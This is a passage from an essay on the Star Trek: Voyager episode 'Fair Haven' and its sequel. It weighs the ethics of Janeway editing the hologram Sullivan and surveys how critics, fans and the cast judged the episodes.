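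If Sullivan is a person, Janeway wronged somebody by rewriting him, whether or not her edits created a new man. Petersen remarks that a robot that started out with fundamentally different desires "would just be a fundamentally different robot". By this reasoning, if her edits were drastic enough, nobody brainwashed the Sullivan she slept with, because he began his existence that day, educated and single. But then the original Sullivan is gone, like Frannie, which is worse than altering him.

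It is more natural to think that Sullivan is the same man after the edits. He keeps his name and his pub, and apparently the kindness and humour that the blog review *Fair Haven* noticed in him before. People remain themselves when they get an education, but they normally live through the years it takes. Janeway gave Sullivan the result at once, and she also removed a marriage from his past. The same review suggests that it would have been clever to have her find the new Sullivan less attractive than the old one. She would then have had to decide whether changing him back was a repair or just another edit.

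### Janeway's final order

At the end Janeway bars herself from modifying Sullivan, or at least his behaviour, which is roughly what the Doctor advised. This helps Sullivan somewhat, because he can now irritate her without the risk that she will rewrite him. So if they meet again, she can learn more from his affection than she could before.

But Janeway gives the order only after she has made him the way she likes him. He keeps the education and the stubble, and Frannie stays deleted. The order may even make these changes harder to undo, since she would have to modify him again to restore his old character. She doesn't ask him whether he would like that, and he doesn't know the order exists.

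The order doesn't bind anyone else, either. In "Spirit Folk", Paris and Kim try to repair Sullivan's program, and Torres talks as if Janeway had never given the order. Even if it holds, a captain could presumably cancel it or tell an engineer to make the change for her.

The crew can also still switch Sullivan off. In "Spirit Folk", according to DeCandido, he gives Janeway a copy of Edmund Spenser's *The Faerie Queene* to tell her what the villagers are saying about her. The conversation becomes awkward, and she ends the program.

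## How critics, fans and the cast judged it

"Fair Haven" now has a reputation as one of the worst episodes of *Voyager*, but the first reviewers disagreed about it. TrekToday's episode guide lists scores of 3 out of 5 from Jim Wright of Delta Blues, 2 out of 4 from Jamahl Epsicokhan, and 3 out of 10 from David Sluss of Cynics Corner. Hines, who gave no score, complained that the episode took about 45 minutes to come to the point, but thought the "well-crafted confessional" between Janeway and the Doctor was worth the wait.

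Epsicokhan had disliked the premise since hearing of it a month or two before the broadcast. He credited Robin Burger's script with raising the questions he had been asking, though he didn't think it settled them, and he concluded that Janeway "deserves better than a hologram". He also thought the series had almost no chance of returning to these issues, though the sequel followed about a month later.

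Several later critics were much harsher. Bernd Schneider's *Star Trek Voyager (VOY) Season 6 Reviews*, on Ex Astris Scientia, gives the episode 1 point and the next one, "Blink of an Eye", 10. Mooney, writing in 2018, called it terrible "from top to bottom". DeCandido gave it zero in 2021, and in his overview of the sixth season he counted it and "Spirit Folk" among the three biggest embarrassments in the history of *Star Trek*. But the blog review *Fair Haven* (2025) gives it 3 out of 10, the same score Sluss gave it 25 years earlier, and calls it pleasant, well made and boring, "the ultimate 'meh' episode".

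Lists of the worst episodes disagree about "Fair Haven" more than its reputation suggests. WhatCulture's *Star Trek: 20 Worst Episodes Ever*, which covers all the series, ranks it sixth. But WhatCulture left it off a list of the ten worst *Voyager* episodes, according to Redshirts Always Die's *TrekCulture reveals their 10 worst Star Trek* (2022). These rankings contradict each other, since the sixth-worst episode of all *Star Trek* must also be among the ten worst of its own series, so such lists probably depend a good deal on who compiles them. SlashFilm's *The 5 Worst Episodes Of Star Trek* also omits it.

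"Spirit Folk" appears on all three lists. Schneider and DeCandido both gave it zero, although DeCandido liked some things in it better than in "Fair Haven", such as the references to real books and the sight of Harry Kim kissing a cow. WhatCulture jokes that the producers needed two episodes to realise what the audience knew after five minutes. That's a little unfair, because the producers had no audience reaction to learn from. Christopher L. Bennett points out under DeCandido's review that the final draft of "Spirit Folk" is dated 29 November 1999, six weeks before "Fair Haven" aired.

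Ordinary viewers may dislike the two episodes less than the critics do. Trekking with Dennis' *Star Trek "Bottom Fives"* lists the five *Voyager* episodes with the lowest IMDb user ratings in September 2025. Those ratings range from 5.0 to 6.0, and neither Irish episode is on the list, so both must have been rated about 6.0 or higher. However, the people who rate single episodes of an old series are mostly fans, and we can't tell from their ratings whether they minded the accents, the love story or the deleted wife.

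### What the critics disliked

Critics object most angrily to the episode's portrayal of the Irish. DeCandido calls the setting "revolting" and traces its drunken, lazy, philandering villagers to racist assumptions about Irish immigrants in the United States. Mooney notes that the two main villagers are the town drunk and the publican, and that the shop signs are in Irish while the road signs are in English. He thinks the crew studies the villagers with the curiosity *Star Trek* usually reserves for aliens. Both critics compare the episode with "Up the Long Ladder", a *Next Generation* story about backward Irish colonists who come aboard with their livestock, though Mooney considers "Fair Haven" slightly better.

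The portrayal of religion is no more convincing. Commenters under DeCandido's reviews noticed that the Doctor, as the village priest, never mentions God or Jesus. The Doctor also prescribes ten Our Fathers when Seamus confesses to breaking the Fifth Commandment, which for Catholics, unlike most Protestants, is the one against killing.

Schneider is more forgiving, and thinks an authentic village would have been less fun. The fan who opened MetaFilter's rewatch similarly argues that a program for relaxing in doesn't need to be miserable. The story could easily have supported this defence, since Tom Paris is an enthusiast building a holiday spot, which needn't be accurate. But the script has Janeway, supposedly an expert on Irish history, quibble over a harp and otherwise admire his work. The MetaFilter commenter mordax would have minded the clichés less if the characters hadn't insisted that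 the place was authentic. This criticism of the script seems right to me, though it wouldn't satisfy DeCandido, who objects to the stereotypes themselves.

Few reviewers found the romance convincing. WhatCulture finds "absolutely zero chemistry" between the two actors. Mooney blames the casting of Fintan McKeown, whose intense stare makes some of Sullivan's flirting sound like a serial killer's. Epsicokhan rather likes McKeown, especially his confusion in the farewell scene, but thinks Kate Mulgrew overplays Janeway's good mood, and sees far more chemistry in a short exchange between Janeway and Chakotay on the bridge. The 2025 blog review instead credits Mulgrew with keeping the episode watchable almost single-handedly. Mark Watches (2017) objects that a brief meeting is not enough to make a sensible captain program herself a boyfriend.

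DeCandido couldn't see why nobody had saved the program, and he thinks the writers destroyed the village to create "artificial pathos" for a story that had none of its own. He found even more to object to in "Spirit Folk." The villagers cripple the holodeck by shooting a control panel with a simulated rifle, and Torres decides that the program can't run around the clock, although a bar owner in *Deep Space Nine* manages this with cheaper equipment. One of his readers suggests the software was faulty because Paris wrote Fair Haven in his spare time and nobody tested it. That would explain a good deal, but the episode doesn't say so.

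Few critics object to what Janeway does to Sullivan. Hines and Epsicokhan both discussed the editing in January 2000, but they were concerned with how it affected Janeway's grip on reality or her enjoyment of the affair. Schneider writes that she "behaves like a teen girl" and ought to know better at about forty. Mark Watches worries that other crew members would notice the changes to Sullivan, the landlord of the only pub. When the story turns to the heartbroken Sullivan, Mark Watches wants it to go back to Janeway because "She's more important!"

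Mooney comes closest to making Sullivan's position a reason for disliking the episode. He complains that it barely addresses Sullivan's "autonomy and individuality", but he spends far more time on the stereotypes, the casting and the treatment of Janeway. SFDebris raised the possibility of murder, but the reader who relays his argument thinks the episode should have paid more attention to Janeway's feelings, since she is the real person.

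Most of these critics probably don't believe the holographic villagers can be wronged. SlashFilm's writer, though, describes the villagers of "Spirit Folk" as gaining rudimentary consciousness, and then remarks that it would be easy to delete the whole place. If the villagers are conscious, the ease of deleting them is not a reason to do it.

### The argument over Janeway's sex life

DeCandido thinks Janeway has nothing to be embarrassed about. He says most people use the holodeck for sex, so her scruples are "absurd". Mooney also sees no reason for shame, but he blames the writers for making her feel it. He finds something "sordid and trashy" in building a whole episode around what he regards as masturbation, and takes this as a sign of television's unease about women's desire. He contrasts Janeway with Jadzia Dax, an officer in *Deep Space Nine*, who cheerfully uses the holosuites for the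 same purpose in a throwaway scene.

The comparison shows that *Star Trek* could be relaxed about a woman using a hologram for pleasure, but not that the writers would have been more relaxed about a man. DeCandido points out that William Riker and Geordi La Forge had fallen for holodeck characters before Janeway did, and La Forge's romance also took up an episode. Mooney has a stronger case when he compares Janeway with the male captains, who had more romances. Fuller had conceded the double standard when he discussed her isolation.

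On MetaFilter, the fan who opened the discussion summed up the episode as "Janeway gets some" and considered the affair "a completely adult thing to do". Another commenter, mordax, agreed that Janeway was doing nothing wrong and found the story unusually sex-positive for its time, but still hated it. Mordax said that watching her edit the barman felt like watching her "pick out a sex toy", and wanted to give her some privacy.

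While mordax suspects that misogyny makes some viewers harsher on a woman with desires, mordax had felt the same embarrassment for Paris when he showed Kim a holographic girlfriend. Others found the editing scene believable. One MetaFilter commenter likened it to players modifying characters in the video game *Skyrim*, and a reader of Mooney's blog thought most of the male crew would have made something far more pornographic.

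### The defenders

*Janeway, Fair Haven and the Romantic Making of A Heroine*, an essay on the official *Star Trek* site, is the fullest defence of the episode. It attributes much of the episode's bad name to contempt for romance novels, arguing that viewers who think such books are bad also think less of Janeway for behaving like a heroine in one. Drawing on writers on the genre, the essay defines a romance novel as one that is mainly about two people falling in love and ends happily. It concludes that enjoying one means believing you deserve a happy ending, and that Janeway's ability to believe this after six years lost in space is perhaps the most inspiring thing about her.

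This is a good answer to anyone who thinks falling in love makes a captain weak, but it's less effective against the critics who wanted a better romance. Epsicokhan complained that the two leads weren't compelling together, and Mooney would have welcomed another love story as good as "Counterpoint". "Fair Haven" also breaks the second rule, since Janeway says goodbye to Sullivan and puts him into storage. The essay gets around this by counting her hopes as the happy ending. It acknowledges her guilt about modifying him, but treats it as a conflict within the heroine and doesn't consider what the hero might have wanted.

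Other defenders simply enjoy the episode. In May 2021, five days after DeCandido published his zero rating, *#79* of the podcast It's Got Star Trek described the two Irish stories as "often denigrated, but whimsically worthy", and its hosts promised to get steadily drunker as they discussed them.

A Gizmodo writer who once called "Fair Haven" bad now considers it "extremely good, actually", having "grown and matured as a *Star Trek* fan". The writer likes that Janeway "gets very horny" and gives the "iconic" order to delete the hologram's wife, but doesn't claim that she behaves well.

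That order is better remembered than the rest of the script. The 2025 blog review places it below solemn quotations from Kirk, Picard and Sisko about risk, freedom and conscience, as Janeway's contribution to the captains' wisdom. The reviewer admits this is unfair, but loves the "slightly sadistic eagerness" of Mulgrew's delivery and calls the line the only memorable thing in the episode. The joke depends on hearing the order as something done to a person, since deleting a file would not be sadistic.

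### Mulgrew and the other actors

In the *Star Trek: Monthly* interview that Mooney quotes, Mulgrew said she had found the idea of the romance "a bit dubious at first" and had hoped that Janeway's first important romance would be "with a person". Then she decided it was intriguing and threw herself into it. She thought it understandable that Janeway would let her fantasy take over, and that it would eventually catch up with her.

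Mulgrew was less diplomatic in front of fans. At Starfest, a Denver convention, in April 2000, she apparently said that she had lobbied for a romance for Janeway and got "Air". *Kate Mulgrew Con Report* (Christian, 2000) summarises her remarks from a fan site's account. The convention took place only three months after the broadcast, so the story's later reputation can't explain her dislike of it.

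In later years she called the hologram romance "the stupidest thing", because the writers had "that gorgeous guy in Counterpoint" and Janeway's first officer available. The official site's essay mentions a hidden clip on the *Voyager* box set in which she shivers as she describes Janeway falling in love with a hologram. She is also said to have marched into executive producer Rick Berman's office and asked, "What are you smoking?" That story comes from a MetaFilter commenter who found it on a fan encyclopedia and called it an alleged quotation, so it may be embellished. She complained throughout that Janeway deserved a real man, which is close to Epsicokhan's verdict.

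Garrett Wang and Robert Duncan McNeill, who played Kim and Paris, discussed the episode on their rewatch podcast, *The Delta Flyers*, on 30 October 2022. They talked for 124 minutes, nearly three times the episode's running time.

### Sullivan's return

Sullivan reappeared in "Twovix", the fourth-season premiere of the animated comedy *Star Trek: Lower Decks*. The show's junior officers help escort Voyager to Earth, where it will become a museum. Ward explains in *Below Deck with Lower Decks* that a giant virus shorts out the holodeck controls and releases several of the ship's old characters: Sullivan and two villains, a murderous clown and Dr Chaotica from the *Captain Proton* program. Ward admits that Sullivan was never particularly malevolent and supposes that the writers included him to punish both the characters and "us", the viewers.

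The Escapist observes that "Twovix" deliberately draws on some of *Voyager*'s most divisive episodes, including "Threshold", in which Janeway and Paris turn into salamanders. Sullivan's cameo is therefore a joke for people who remember how badly "Fair Haven" was received. It also reverses the original situation, with Ensign Mariner, a junior officer, screaming and pushing the faces of two Sullivans away from hers in one scene.
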